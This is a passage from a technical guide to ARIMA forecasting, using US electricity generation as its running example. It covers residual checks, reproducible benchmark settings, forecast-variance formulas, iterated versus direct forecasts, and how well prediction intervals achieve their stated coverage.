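Approximation cannot explain every disagreement. In the bug report *fable::ARIMA() compared to forecast::auto.arima()*, Hyndman (posting as robjhyndman, 2025) ran both packages on the logarithm of the classic monthly airline passenger series. The series has 144 observations and a seasonal period of 12, just short of both thresholds. The forecast package chose ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)₁₂, and fable chose ARIMA(2,0,0)(0,1,1)₁₂ with drift. The packages had chosen different values of d before the search for p and q began.

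This disagreement matters more at long horizons. The fable model's coefficients imply that growth always returns to about 12.5% a year, while the forecast package's model has no fixed growth rate and projects the recent one. Their AICc values, −488.8 and −483.2, can't be compared because the models are differenced a different number of times. Someone who needs a five-year forecast has to decide whether a permanent growth rate of 12.5% is believable.

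### Checking the selected model

The search returns the best-scoring candidate it fitted, which may still be a poor model. The first check is whether the residuals are correlated with their own past values. For white noise, about 95% of the correlations should lie within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.27 for the 54 yearly changes in electricity generation. The first ten residual correlations for the random walk with drift are 0.12, 0.07, −0.16, 0.16, 0.04, −0.01, −0.08, −0.18, 0.04 and −0.08, all within the limits.

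Ten moderate correlations can still be suspicious together. The Ljung–Box test combines the first K of them into one statistic:

Q = n(n + 2)[r_1²/(n − 1) + r_2²/(n − 2) + … + r_K²/(n − K)]

Here r_k is the correlation between residuals k periods apart. If the model is adequate, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − p − q degrees of freedom. In a seasonal model, the seasonal orders P and Q are also subtracted. The subtraction is needed because fitting these coefficients to the data makes the residual correlations smaller than those of true white noise. Including a constant does not change the degrees of freedom.

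For the random walk with drift, the ten correlations give a statistic of 7.4. The model has no lagged terms, so the test has ten degrees of freedom and the p-value is 0.68. The test gives no reason to add terms. The same statistic from an ARIMA(2,1,2) would have six degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.28.

Software doesn't always subtract the number of coefficients from the number of lags. R Works tested the residuals of ARIMA(2,1,1)(1,0,1)₂₄ at 48 lags and reported a p-value of 0.307, which corresponds to 48 degrees of freedom. The model has five lagged coefficients, so the right number is 43 and the p-value is about 0.15, which still passes but by a smaller margin. In fable the user has to supply the number of coefficients, while the forecast package's `checkresiduals()` function works it out. That function had an error in the calculation until version 8.21, according to the package's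 change log.

A high p-value also doesn't prove that the model is complete. The blogger's residuals passed the test despite a large spike in correlation at a lag of 23 hours, because the other 47 lags diluted it. The plot is therefore worth checking as well as the p-value.

The drift needs a separate check, because a one-step criterion barely responds to errors that build up over years. The simplest check is to multiply the drift by the longest horizon and judge whether the result is plausible. The drift in the ARIMA(2,1,2) for electricity adds about 660 billion kilowatt-hours over ten years, which looked reasonable in 2003 because growth over the previous decade had been about the same. A company with thousands of series can use a rule to flag forecasts that turn negative or go far outside the historical range.

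The last check is to drop the most recent observations and run everything again. These are the random walk with drift's forecasts of electricity generation in 2013, made from four successive origins:

| Last year of data | Drift | Forecast for 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 68.7 | 4,696 |
| 2001 | 66.2 | 4,531 |
| 2002 | 67.2 | 4,598 |
| 2003 | 65.8 | 4,506 |

For a ten-year forecast of this series, the choice of p and q matters much less than where the data end. Dropping the last three years raises the forecast by 190, while switching from the random walk to ARIMA(2,1,2) changes it by only 23. The selected orders can also change as data are added. AICc was lower with an autoregressive term in 2000, but not three years later. If the orders change with each new value, the simpler model is usually the safer benchmark.

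### Settings to report

Reproducing an auto-ARIMA benchmark requires knowing at least which function and version were used, because the same function can give different results in different versions. According to the forecast package's change log, a bug in version 3.23 made the search return ARIMA(0,0,0) about half the time, until version 3.24 fixed it in July 2012. The bug would have made the benchmark easier for a new method to beat.

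A reproducible report gives:

- the software, its version and the exact function call
- the data, with first and last dates, any transformation and the treatment of missing values
- the seasonal period
- the values of d and D, and the tests that chose them
- the information criterion
- the type of search (stepwise or full) and the limits on the orders
- whether the search used the exact likelihood or CSS
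- the selected orders and the estimated coefficients, including any constant
- for a test with several forecast origins, whether the software chose new orders at each origin or only re-estimated the coefficients

The selected orders are the most useful item to report, because readers can then fit the model without repeating the search. In the forecast package, `Arima(y, order = c(2,1,2), include.drift = TRUE)` fits the electricity model regardless of the search's current defaults. The reported coefficients let readers confirm that their fit reached the same maximum of the likelihood.

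## Carrying the one-step variance to longer horizons

The ARIMA(2,1,2) for US electricity generation has an estimated one-step variance of 2,262, so its error for 2004 should typically be about 48 billion kilowatt-hours. The error for 2013 depends on ten years of shocks and on how much of each shock the model carries forward. In a random walk every shock keeps its full effect, so the variance h years ahead is hσ², where σ² is the one-step variance. Other ARIMA models need a separate weight for each shock.

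### Iterating the forecast

An iterated forecast applies the one-step equation repeatedly, replacing unknown future values with their forecasts and future shocks with zero, as in the ARIMA(1,1,1) example worked by hand earlier.

The forecasts that Hyndman and Khandakar print for electricity can be checked this way. The equation for 2006 includes the shocks of 2004 and 2005, which are both still in the future, so they drop out. That leaves the average rise of 66.16 and the two preceding forecast rises, 120.96 for 2004 and 1.39 for 2005:

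rise in 2006 = 66.16 − 1.3032 × (1.39 − 66.16) − 0.4332 × (120.96 − 66.16) = 126.8

Adding this to the 2005 forecast of 3,970.4 gives 4,097.2 for 2006, which matches the published output. Because the first coefficient is negative, large and small rises alternate, and the difference between them shrinks as the horizon grows.

### The forecast error as a weighted sum of shocks

Suppose for now that the parameters are known exactly. The forecast then goes wrong only because it set the h future shocks to zero. The last of them, e_{T+h}, affects y_{T+h} in full. The one before it has had one period to work through the model, so its effect is ψ_1 times its size, and the earliest has had h − 1 periods:

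error at horizon h = e_{T+h} + ψ_1e_{T+h−1} + … + ψ_{h−1}e_{T+1}

Kushnarev derives this by writing y_{T+h} as a weighted sum of past and future shocks, in which the past shocks make up the forecast and the future ones the error. When the model includes differencing, the sum over the infinite past does not converge, but the error still contains only h shocks. The course notes *ARIMA Models* prove the same formula without the infinite sum.

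The shocks are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

V_h = σ²(1 + ψ_1² + ψ_2² + … + ψ²_{h−1})

Each further period adds one term, which gives a simple update starting from V_1 = σ²:

V_h = V_{h−1} + σ²ψ²_{h−1}

To find the weights, imagine a series that has been at zero forever, leave out the constant, and give the model a single shock of 1. The values that follow are the ψ-weights. As a formula, multiply the autoregressive polynomial by (1 − B)^d and write the result as 1 − a_1B − a_2B² − …, so that the a's are the coefficients on past levels. Then ψ_0 = 1 and

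ψ_j = θ_j + a_1ψ_{j−1} + a_2ψ_{j−2} + … + a_{p+d}ψ_{j−p−d}

where θ_j is zero beyond lag q and any ψ with a negative index is zero.

For the electricity model,

(1 + 1.3032B + 0.4332B²)(1 − B) = 1 + 0.3032B − 0.8700B² − 0.4332B³

so the coefficients on past levels are −0.3032, 0.8700 and 0.4332. The moving-average coefficients are 1.5284 and 0.8340. The first weights are

ψ_1 = 1.5284 − 0.3032 = 1.2252

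ψ_2 = 0.8340 − 0.3032 × 1.2252 + 0.8700 = 1.3325

ψ_3 = −0.3032 × 1.3325 + 0.8700 × 1.2252 + 0.4332 = 1.0951

Later weights swing around 1.23, the long-run effect calculated earlier, and gradually settle there.

The same weights can be used to update existing forecasts when a new value arrives. In Hitchcock's lecture slides, *Chapter 9, Part 2*, the updated forecast for j periods later is the old forecast plus ψ_j times the latest one-step error. If generation in 2004 had been 100 below forecast, the forecast for 2005 would have fallen by 123 and the one for 2013 by 119 (ψ_9 is 1.19). Rerunning the forecast with unchanged coefficients gives the same result.

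### The recursion inside the software

R's arima() function reaches the same variances by another route. It keeps a short list of numbers, the state, containing everything about the past that matters for the future. The state x_t changes according to

x_t = F x_{t−1} + g e_t

where F is a fixed matrix and g is a vector that says how a new shock enters. One way to set this up makes the series itself the first element of the state. If P_h is the covariance matrix of the error in forecasting the state h periods ahead, then

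P_h = F P_{h−1} F′ + σ²gg′

and V_h is the top-left element of P_h. (F′ is F with its rows and columns swapped.) The first term carries forward the existing uncertainty, and the second adds the new shock.

The simplest case is a model with one autoregressive term, usually written AR(1). Its state is just the latest value, so F is φ, g is 1 and the recursion becomes

V_h = φ²V_{h−1} + σ²

With φ = 0.8 and σ = 1, the forecast variances for the first four steps are 1, 1.64, 2.05 and 2.31, and they approach 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. That limit is the variance of the series, because the latest value eventually stops helping to predict future ones. Hitchcock's example uses 35 measurements of a colour property, with φ = 0.57 and a one-step variance of 24.8. Its 95% interval is 19.5 wide at one step, 22.5 at two and 23.8 at ten, so most of the widening happens by the second step.

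An ARIMA(0,1,1) needs two elements, y_t and θe_t, because next period's value depends on both. With θ = −0.6 and σ = 1, the first covariance matrix has rows (1, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.36). F adds the two elements, so the two-step variance is the sum of all four entries, 0.16, plus 1 for the new shock, which gives 1.16. The ψ-weights give the same variance, since ψ_1 = 1 + θ = 0.4 and 1 + 0.4² = 1.16.

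The matrix version is worth the extra work when the current state is uncertain, because the ψ-weight formula takes that state as known. If the last value of a random walk is missing, P_0 is σ² instead of zero, and the forecast for the next period has variance 2σ².

### How fast the variance grows

With σ set to 1, the weights alone determine the growth:

| Model | ψ-weights | V_2 | V_10 | V_50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
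| AR(1), φ = 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, … | 1.64 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1), θ = −0.6 | 1, 0.4, 0.4, … | 1.16 | 2.44 | 8.84 |
| Random walk | 1, 1, 1, … | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 1, 2, 3, … | 5 | 385 | 42,925 |

The ARIMA(0,1,1)'s forecast variance grows without limit, but at ten periods it is still lower than the stationary AR(1)'s. Because only 40% of each shock is permanent, it does not overtake the AR(1)'s until the 13th period. Differencing once guarantees wide intervals eventually, but over a few periods the other coefficients can affect the width more.

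The value of σ differs between models because each leaves different residuals when fitted to the same data. For electricity, it is about 83 for the random walk without drift, 51 with drift, 66 for the ARIMA(0,2,0) and 48 for the ARIMA(2,1,2). The two random walks have identical ψ-weights, but the larger σ without drift makes the standard error at ten years 262 instead of 161. The ARIMA(2,1,2) has the smallest one-step standard error, but it amplifies each shock, so by the second year its standard error is 75, compared with 72 for the random walk with drift.

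### Intervals and threshold probabilities

If the shocks are normal, the forecast error at every horizon is normal too, since it is a weighted sum of them. The 80% interval is the forecast ± 1.28√V_h, and the 95% interval is the forecast ± 1.96√V_h. For the ARIMA(2,1,2), the calculation gives:

| Year | Latest weight, ψ_{h−1} | V_h | Standard error | Forecast | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
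| 2004 | 1.000 | 2,262 | 47.6 | 3,969 | 3,908 to 4,030 | 3,876 to 4,062 |
| 2005 | 1.225 | 5,658 | 75.2 | 3,970 | 3,874 to 4,067 | 3,823 to 4,118 |
| 2006 | 1.333 | 9,674 | 98.4 | 4,097 | 3,971 to 4,223 | 3,904 to 4,290 |
| 2007 | 1.095 | 12,387 | 111.3 | 4,112 | 3,970 to 4,255 | 3,894 to 4,330 |
| 2008 | 1.358 | 16,558 | 128.7 | 4,219 | 4,054 to 4,384 | 3,966 to 4,471 |
| 2013 | 1.194 | 33,280 | 182.4 | 4,529 | 4,295 to 4,763 | 4,172 to 4,887 |

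These intervals match Hyndman and Khandakar's published output, which confirms that the software uses this formula. The formula omits uncertainty in the estimated drift, which would make the 2013 interval about 8% wider. The software does adjust its estimate of σ² for the number of coefficients, dividing the sum of squared residuals by 49 (54 changes minus five coefficients).

Hyndman and Khandakar also fit an exponential smoothing model to the series. Its 95% interval for 2013 runs from 3,012 to 5,730, which is 3.8 times as wide as the ARIMA model's, even though they describe the two models' errors on the fitting data as very similar. The interval is wider partly because the smoothing model's errors are a percentage of the level. A typical error of 2.6% is 101 at the level forecast for 2004, about twice the ARIMA model's 48. The smoothing model's slope can also change. A shock of 1 raises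 the level by 1 in the first year and by about another 0.22 in every later year, so the weights on past shocks keep growing, while the ARIMA model's level off at 1.23. We cannot tell from 55 observations whether the slope is fixed, but that assumption affects the 2013 interval far more than the choice of p and q does.

A forecaster can also calculate the probability of passing a threshold by dividing the distance from the forecast to the threshold by the standard error and looking up the result in the normal distribution. For example, a grid planner in 2003 might have wanted to know the chance that generation would exceed 4,800 in 2013. For the ARIMA(2,1,2), the threshold is (4,800 − 4,529)/182.4 = 1.49 standard errors above the forecast, which gives 6.9%. The random walk with drift gives 3.4% if only future shocks are counted and 4.6% if uncertainty about the drift is included. The smoothing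 model gives about 27%, if its errors are roughly normal at that horizon.

The two ARIMA models have similar intervals, but one threshold probability is twice the other because small differences in the standard error have a large proportional effect in the tails. The assumption of normal shocks also matters most there. It would be reasonable to report such a probability as "about 5%", but 4.6% would be too precise. For planning, it is sometimes easier to start with a probability and find the corresponding level. According to the ARIMA(2,1,2), generation in 2013 has a 10% chance of exceeding 4,763, the upper end of the 80% interval.

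How often intervals like these contain the outcome in practice is a separate question, which needs data from many series.

### Returning from logarithms

When the model is for the logarithm of a series, V_h is a variance on the logarithmic scale. As with the random walk, the back-transformed interval keeps its probability, because the exponential function preserves order, and the back-transformed point forecast is a median. With normal shocks, the exact formula for the mean is

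mean = median × e^(V_h/2)

By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the logarithm of the solar-panel price fell by 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over the 17 years from 2013 to 2030, shocks alone give V = 17 × 0.15² = 0.38. The median forecast for 2030 is 18% of the 2013 price, with a 95% interval from 5% to 61%. The mean is 22%, about a fifth higher than the median. For electricity, the logarithmic standard deviation is only about 0.036, so the mean forecast ten years ahead is less than 1% above the median.

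The simpler factor of 1 + V/2 comes from a more general rule. The rule, as given by tidyverts, the project behind the fable package, adds half the variance times the second derivative of the back-transformation to the back-transformed forecast. For a series modelled as square roots, the correction is V and is exact.

Whether to report the median or the mean depends on how the forecast will be scored. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* labels the median the minimum mean absolute error prediction, and the user can choose the mean to minimise squared error instead. A benchmark judged by MASE should therefore use medians, while one judged by root mean squared error should use means. Comparing one model's medians with another's means gives one of them a small unfair advantage.

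The correction to an h-step forecast should use V_h, as in the formula above. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained networks with econometric benchmarks for forecasting volatility, or how much asset prices move. Its ARMA benchmark forecasts the logarithm of volatility h steps ahead, then applies a single correction based on the one-step residual variance. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, V_h is up to 2.8 times the one-step variance, so this correction would make long-horizon forecasts of the mean too low. The effect may be small if the residual variance is small.

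### Paths and totals

Each interval in the electricity table is for one year on its own. The errors in different years are closely related, because they share shocks. A surprise in 2004 affects the error in every later year. The covariance between the errors at horizons h and h + k is

σ²(ψ_0ψ_k + ψ_1ψ_{k+1} + … + ψ_{h−1}ψ_{h+k−1})

For a random walk, the forecast errors h and h + k steps ahead have covariance hσ² and correlation √(h/(h + k)). The correlation is 0.95 between the errors nine and ten years ahead, and 0.32 between the errors one and ten years ahead.

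This matters to anyone who needs a total. Suppose a fuel supplier wants an interval for all the electricity generated from 2004 to 2013. The ARIMA(2,1,2) forecasts sum to 42,357. A shock in 2004 affects all ten years of the total, while a shock in 2013 affects only one, so each shock's weight is now a running sum of ψ-weights:

variance of total = σ²[1 + (1 + ψ_1)² + … + (1 + ψ_1 + … + ψ_9)²]

The ten-year total has a standard error of 1,121 and a 95% interval of 42,357 ± 2,197. Adding the ten yearly variances, as if the errors were independent, would give ± 829, which is far too narrow. Adding the endpoints of the yearly intervals would give ± 2,492, which is 13% too wide because it treats the errors as perfectly correlated. For a random walk, the ten-year total has a variance of 385σ², the same as a single ten-year-ahead forecast from an ARIMA(0,2,0), because summing the values has the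 same effect on the weights as one more round of integration.

Shocks shared by two forecast errors cancel when the quantity of interest is a change. In a random walk, the error in forecasting the rise from 2012 to 2013 is a single shock, with standard deviation σ. The errors for the two years have variances 9σ² and 10σ², so treating them as independent would give a standard deviation of √(9 + 10)σ ≈ 4.4σ.

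The yearly intervals also do not contain the whole path with 95% probability. If the ten errors were independent, all ten outcomes would fall inside their intervals 60% of the time. For a random walk with known parameters, the probability is higher, about 81%, because a path that stays inside the interval one year tends to stay inside it the next. To contain all ten years of the random walk with 95% probability, a band has to extend 2.56 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Similarly, the probability of exceeding 4,800 at some point by 2013 is higher than the probability of exceeding it in 2013 itself, and can be almost twice as high for a random walk without drift.

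A forecaster can answer all these questions by simulation, without a new formula for each one. The computer draws a set of future shocks, either from a normal distribution or from the model's residuals, and runs the equation forward to produce one possible future path. After several thousand repetitions, the forecaster calculates the total, the maximum or any other quantity for each path and reads off the percentiles across paths. Hyndman and Khandakar used 5,000 paths for one set of electricity prediction intervals that had no exact formula. Each simulation must cover the whole path, because simulating each year separately would lose the correlation between years.

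### Iterated or direct?

All of this assumes that a model fitted to one-step errors also describes longer horizons. Direct forecasting avoids that assumption by fitting a separate model for each horizon. For a ten-year forecast of a series that needs one difference, the forecaster regresses past ten-year changes on the yearly changes that came before them, then applies the fitted equation to the latest yearly changes.

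The simplest direct model for electricity has no lagged terms and uses only the average ten-year change, 696, which gives a forecast of 4,544 for 2013. The 45 ten-year changes have a standard deviation of 176, close to the 161 from the random walk with drift and the 182 from the ARIMA(2,1,2), which is mildly reassuring for both. But the changes overlap so heavily that they contain barely five separate decades, and estimating the average from the same few decades makes the standard deviation too low. The direct method needs no assumption about how shocks accumulate, but it has very little information at long horizons.

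Direct forecasts do better when the one-step model is misspecified and iterating it compounds the error. For example, a series might get half its variance from a slow component that keeps 90% of its value each period and half from pure measurement noise. The correlation between neighbouring values is then 0.45, so an AR(1) fitted to the series has φ = 0.45. Iterating it three steps ahead keeps 0.45³ = 9% of today's departure from the mean. The true correlation at three steps is 0.36, which a direct regression would find. With plenty of data, the direct forecast's mean squared error is 8% lower. Adding one lagged error to the AR(1) would also solve the problem, because an ARIMA(1,0,1) can reproduce the correlations at every lag.

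Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, analyse this trade-off for stable linear systems. When the model can represent the system, the iterated one-step model has the lowest error in large samples, because the direct method estimates many more coefficients. When the model wrongly assumes that it observes the whole state, as in the noise example, the direct method can have much less bias. Their analysis does not cover series with unit roots, but *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009) does. In one of its cases, a direct forecast three steps ahead needs fewer past values than the one-step model. So in theory, neither method is always better for differenced series either.

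Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, ran the largest test of these methods up to that time. They took 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices, and applied logarithms and differencing where appropriate. They fitted autoregressions with either a fixed 4 or 12 lags or a number chosen by AIC or BIC from 0 to 12, and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. For most series the forecasts began in January 1979, and they re-estimated every model each month using only earlier data.

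The table shows the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's. A ratio above 1 favours iteration.

| Lags | All series, 3 months | All series, 12 months | All series, 24 months | Prices, wages and money, 12 months | Prices, wages and money, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
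| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At short horizons, the average differences are tiny. At 24 months, iterated forecasts are more accurate on average under every lag rule, and for about a tenth of the series the direct forecast's squared error is at least 20% larger. These results went against much of the earlier theory, which favoured direct forecasts on the grounds that a short autoregression is unlikely to be exactly right. Marcellino and colleagues conclude that the misspecification of the one-step models was too small to outweigh the direct method's extra estimation error.

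The 35 series for prices, wages and money are the exception. With four lags, direct forecasts reduced the squared error by 13% on average at 12 months. With twelve lags the advantage disappeared, which suggests that the four-lag models were too short. Marcellino and colleagues fitted ARIMA models to eight of the price and wage series and found large moving-average coefficients, some above 0.9 in absolute value. A model with such a coefficient is equivalent to an autoregression whose weights fade very slowly, so four lags leave out many sizeable weights. An ARIMA model can capture this pattern with one lagged error, so it should need the direct method less than a short autoregression does. This is an inference, because the study did not test iterated ARIMA forecasts.

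Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, used the same 170 series and again found iterated forecasts best overall among single-series methods, particularly at long horizons. Because the data are the same, this is more a check of the first result than independent evidence. Both studies evaluate only point forecasts, and a model can produce good ten-period forecasts but a poor estimate of V_10.

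For an ARIMA benchmark, iteration is the sensible default. It uses all the one-step data, and its single fitted model supplies the covariances needed for totals and paths, which separate direct models do not. The 2026 volatility comparison runs its main econometric benchmarks in iterated mode and cites Marcellino and colleagues in support. The direct method is worth trying when the series is long relative to the horizon and there is some sign that the one-step model is too simple, such as residual correlations at long lags. In that case, it makes sense to try a longer one-step model as well and compare all the models on held-back data at the horizon that matters.

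## Checking whether the intervals hold, and widening them

The ARIMA(2,1,2) gives a 95% interval of 4,172 to 4,887 for US electricity generation in 2013. The calculation allows for ten years of future shocks but treats everything else as known, including the coefficients, the orders, the distribution of the shocks and the stability of the process. Hyndman explains on Hyndsight that almost all intervals from time-series models are too narrow because they leave out these other sources of uncertainty.

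### What the formula leaves out

Errors in the estimated parameters lower the intervals' coverage. In his 1998 chapter *Prediction intervals*, Chris Chatfield describes the effect as of order 1/n, so it roughly halves when the series doubles in length, and expects it to matter mainly below about 50 observations. It can be larger for persistent series. In *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) simulated series of 120 values from an AR(1) with φ = 0.85 and fitted an AR(1) to each, so the model form was correct and only the parameter estimates could be wrong. The 80% intervals contained 78.7% of outcomes one step ahead and 74.0% ten steps ahead. They attribute the shortfall to bias in the estimates of φ, which is large in small samples when φ is high.

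Choosing the orders from the data lowers coverage further. In *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016), Peter Ellis simulated 10,000 series from an ARIMA(1,1,1), fitted models to 90 values and forecast the next ten. When he supplied the correct orders, coverage was only slightly below the stated 80% and 95%. When auto.arima() chose them, coverage was noticeably lower and fell as the horizon grew. Ellis suspects that wrong choices of d cause much of the shortfall.

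A wrong model can make coverage too low or too high. When Lee and Scholtes fitted an AR(1) to random walks, the 80% intervals contained 67.5% of outcomes ten steps ahead. When they fitted a random walk to the AR(1) series, which differences the series unnecessarily, coverage was 91.6%. Chatfield also cites Draper's comparison of ten econometric models of the oil price, fitted to data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 differed widely, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed about 20% of the total forecast variance to uncertainty about the future within the selected model, the only part that analysts usually count.

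The effect of non-normal shocks on an interval's coverage depends on its stated probability. Shocks from an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean zero and scaled to have standard deviation 1, never fall below −1 but have a long tail above. With known parameters, a normal 80% interval contains 90% of these shocks, a 95% interval contains 94.8%, and a 99% interval contains only 97.2%. All the misses of the 95% interval are above it, so someone planning for high demand would face a 5.2% risk that demand exceeds the upper limit, about twice the stated 2.5%, even though total coverage is almost exactly right.

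Changes in the process after the forecast origin usually lower coverage, as when growth in electricity generation nearly stopped after 2003, but a change before the origin can make intervals too wide. Suppose a random walk has shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and one of its 100 past changes also includes a permanent shift of 10. That shift roughly doubles the estimated variance and makes every interval about 41% too wide. If no further shift occurs, the 80% interval will contain about 93% of outcomes. The 1989 jump in electricity generation had a similar effect. It raised the estimate of σ for the random walk with drift from 39 to 50, and all ten of the five-year-ahead 80% intervals from origins 1989 to 1998 contained the outcome.

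### Coverage on competition data

The best-known measurement of interval coverage is for exponential smoothing. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002) tested an automatic procedure on data from two forecasting competitions. Hyndman later summarised the result as coverage of between 71% and 87% for nominal 95% intervals. This range is a warning, but it comes from an earlier generation of software and was not measured on ARIMA models, so it should not be quoted as their coverage.

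Ellis tested automatic ARIMA directly in freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016), using the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. He fitted each model to the historical part of a series and counted how many of the held-back values fell inside its intervals:

| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Automatic ARIMA, resampled residuals | 70% | 86% |
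| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
| Widest range covered by both models | 83% | 94% |

The shortfall for ARIMA is too large to be chance. Even if each series counted as a single outcome, the standard error of the 80% figure would be only 0.7 percentage points. The averages mostly describe monthly series, though, which supply about 70% of the outcomes because the competition required 18 forecasts of each monthly series and only six of each yearly one.

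Ellis also found that coverage was better for series with longer forecast periods, and suggested that future randomness eventually outweighs the error from using the wrong model. But the length of the forecast period depended on whether the data were monthly, quarterly or yearly, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the horizon from that of the data's frequency. In his simulation, which followed the same series through successive horizons, coverage fell. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* (Ellis, 2016) extended the test to the M1 and tourism competitions and confirmed that intervals for higher-frequency data come closer to their stated coverage. For non-seasonal series, even the widest range covered by both models fell short, so intervals for annual series such as electricity generation may also be too narrow.

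### Measuring coverage on one series

A forecaster can check a benchmark's intervals on the series at hand by using rolling origins, as in time-series cross-validation, and recording whether each outcome falls inside its interval. If software chooses the orders, it has to choose them again at each origin, using only the data available then. The forecaster also needs to calculate coverage separately for each horizon, since pooled results can hide poor coverage at ten steps behind good coverage at one.

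The table shows the results for the random walk with drift on the electricity series, starting from 1969. The intervals include uncertainty about the drift and use the normal multipliers 1.28 and 1.96.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Inside 80% interval | Inside 95% interval | Standard error of the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 | 23 (68%) | 30 (88%) | 4 points |
| 5 years | 30 | 17 (57%) | 22 (73%) | 6 points |
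| 10 years | 25 | 12 (48%) | 19 (76%) | 9 points |

For independent forecasts with true coverage p, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.95 and 34 forecasts, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Even if the one-year intervals were accurate, four or more misses would occur about 9% of the time, so the shortfall is not conclusive. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 475 independent forecasts.

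The formula understates the standard error at longer horizons because consecutive ten-year forecasts share nine of their ten yearly shocks and so tend to miss together. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, show in a model of GDP growth that forecast errors are typically dependent when the periods from forecast to outcome overlap. For a random walk with known parameters and normal shocks, the overlap raises the standard error at ten years from 4.4 points to about 9, so the 25 forecasts contain about as much information on coverage as six independent ones. The standard errors in the table allow for this overlap.

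The intervals fail most clearly at five years, where coverage is 22 points too low, about 3.5 standard errors. The yearly changes up to 1969 had a standard deviation of only 27, compared with 51 for the whole series, so intervals based on those early decades were too narrow for what followed. The 1989 jump also contributed to four of the eight misses of the 95% interval at this horizon. By 2003 the data included the more variable decades, so the intervals for forecasts made then were probably better than these averages suggest.

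Intervals can have correct average coverage even when their misses come in clusters. Christoffersen's test, which Lee and Scholtes apply to one-step intervals, checks both the share of misses and whether one miss makes another more likely. At longer horizons, successive forecasts overlap, which causes misses to cluster even when the intervals are correct, so the test needs adjusting first.

### Scoring width as well as coverage

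A method that gave an infinitely wide interval 19 times out of 20 and an empty one the other time would have exactly 95% coverage and no practical use. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if it falls outside)

Lower scores are better. When an outcome falls outside the interval, the penalty is 40 times its distance from the nearer endpoint for a 95% interval and 10 times for an 80% interval. With these penalties, a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true percentiles.

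Applied to the 34 one-year electricity forecasts, the score changes the comparison between the two random walks:

| Model | 95% coverage | Average 95% width | 95% interval score | 80% coverage | 80% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 94% | 295 | 443 | 65% | 308 |
| Drift | 88% | 158 | 434 | 68% | 229 |

The 95% intervals from the model without drift have almost exactly the right coverage, but they are nearly twice as wide as the drift model's and are centred on a forecast of no growth. All twelve outcomes that fall outside its 80% intervals are above them. The drift model scores slightly better at 95% and much better at 80%. The scores at 95% depend heavily on 1989, so the small difference at that level is weak evidence for the drift model.

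The pinball score measures the accuracy of one forecast percentile. To judge a whole distribution, analysts can average the score over many percentiles. Twice that average approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

### Simulating the parameters

The most direct way to allow for estimation error is to draw new parameters for each simulated future. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, use this procedure:

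1. Draw a value of σ² from the approximate distribution of its estimate.
2. Draw the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with a covariance matrix that reflects their uncertainty, and adjust any draw that violates the model's limits.
3. Simulate future paths with these parameters.
4. Repeat many times and take the interval from the simulated values at each horizon.

They tested it on additive Holt-Winters models, a seasonal form of exponential smoothing that is equivalent to a particular ARIMA model. Their results are ratios of actual to nominal coverage, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, so 100 would be ideal:

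| Data | Observations | Standard formula | Simulated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 95 |

For nominal 95% intervals on monthly data, the ratios imply coverage of about 78% with the formula and 90% with simulation. The gain is largest for short series, as expected. The simulated data always came from the type of model being fitted, so the study does not show how well the method works when the fitted model is of the wrong type. Computing time is no longer an obstacle, since one series took less than a minute on a 1997 Pentium.

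Smith and Jarvis (2015), in *Prediction Intervals with ARIMA Processes*, use a related Monte Carlo method and explain why the intervals can become much wider. A short series that stays within a narrow range may come from a process that returns quickly to a nearby mean or one that returns slowly to a mean far outside that range. With 40 observations and φ = 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 0.1, so 0.95 is hard to rule out. If the shocks have standard deviation 1, the long-run forecast standard error is 1.7 at φ = 0.8 and 3.2 at φ = 0.95. In ordinary regression, their method gives the usual Student's t intervals. The random walk with drift does not need simulation because its formula already covers the drift.

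### Bootstrapping with refitting

A bootstrap builds artificial data from the model's own residuals. Using it to allow for estimation error requires refitting the model each time:

1. Fit the model and centre its residuals on zero.
2. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and run them through the model to create an artificial history as long as the original.
3. Refit the model to the artificial history, ideally letting the software choose the orders again.
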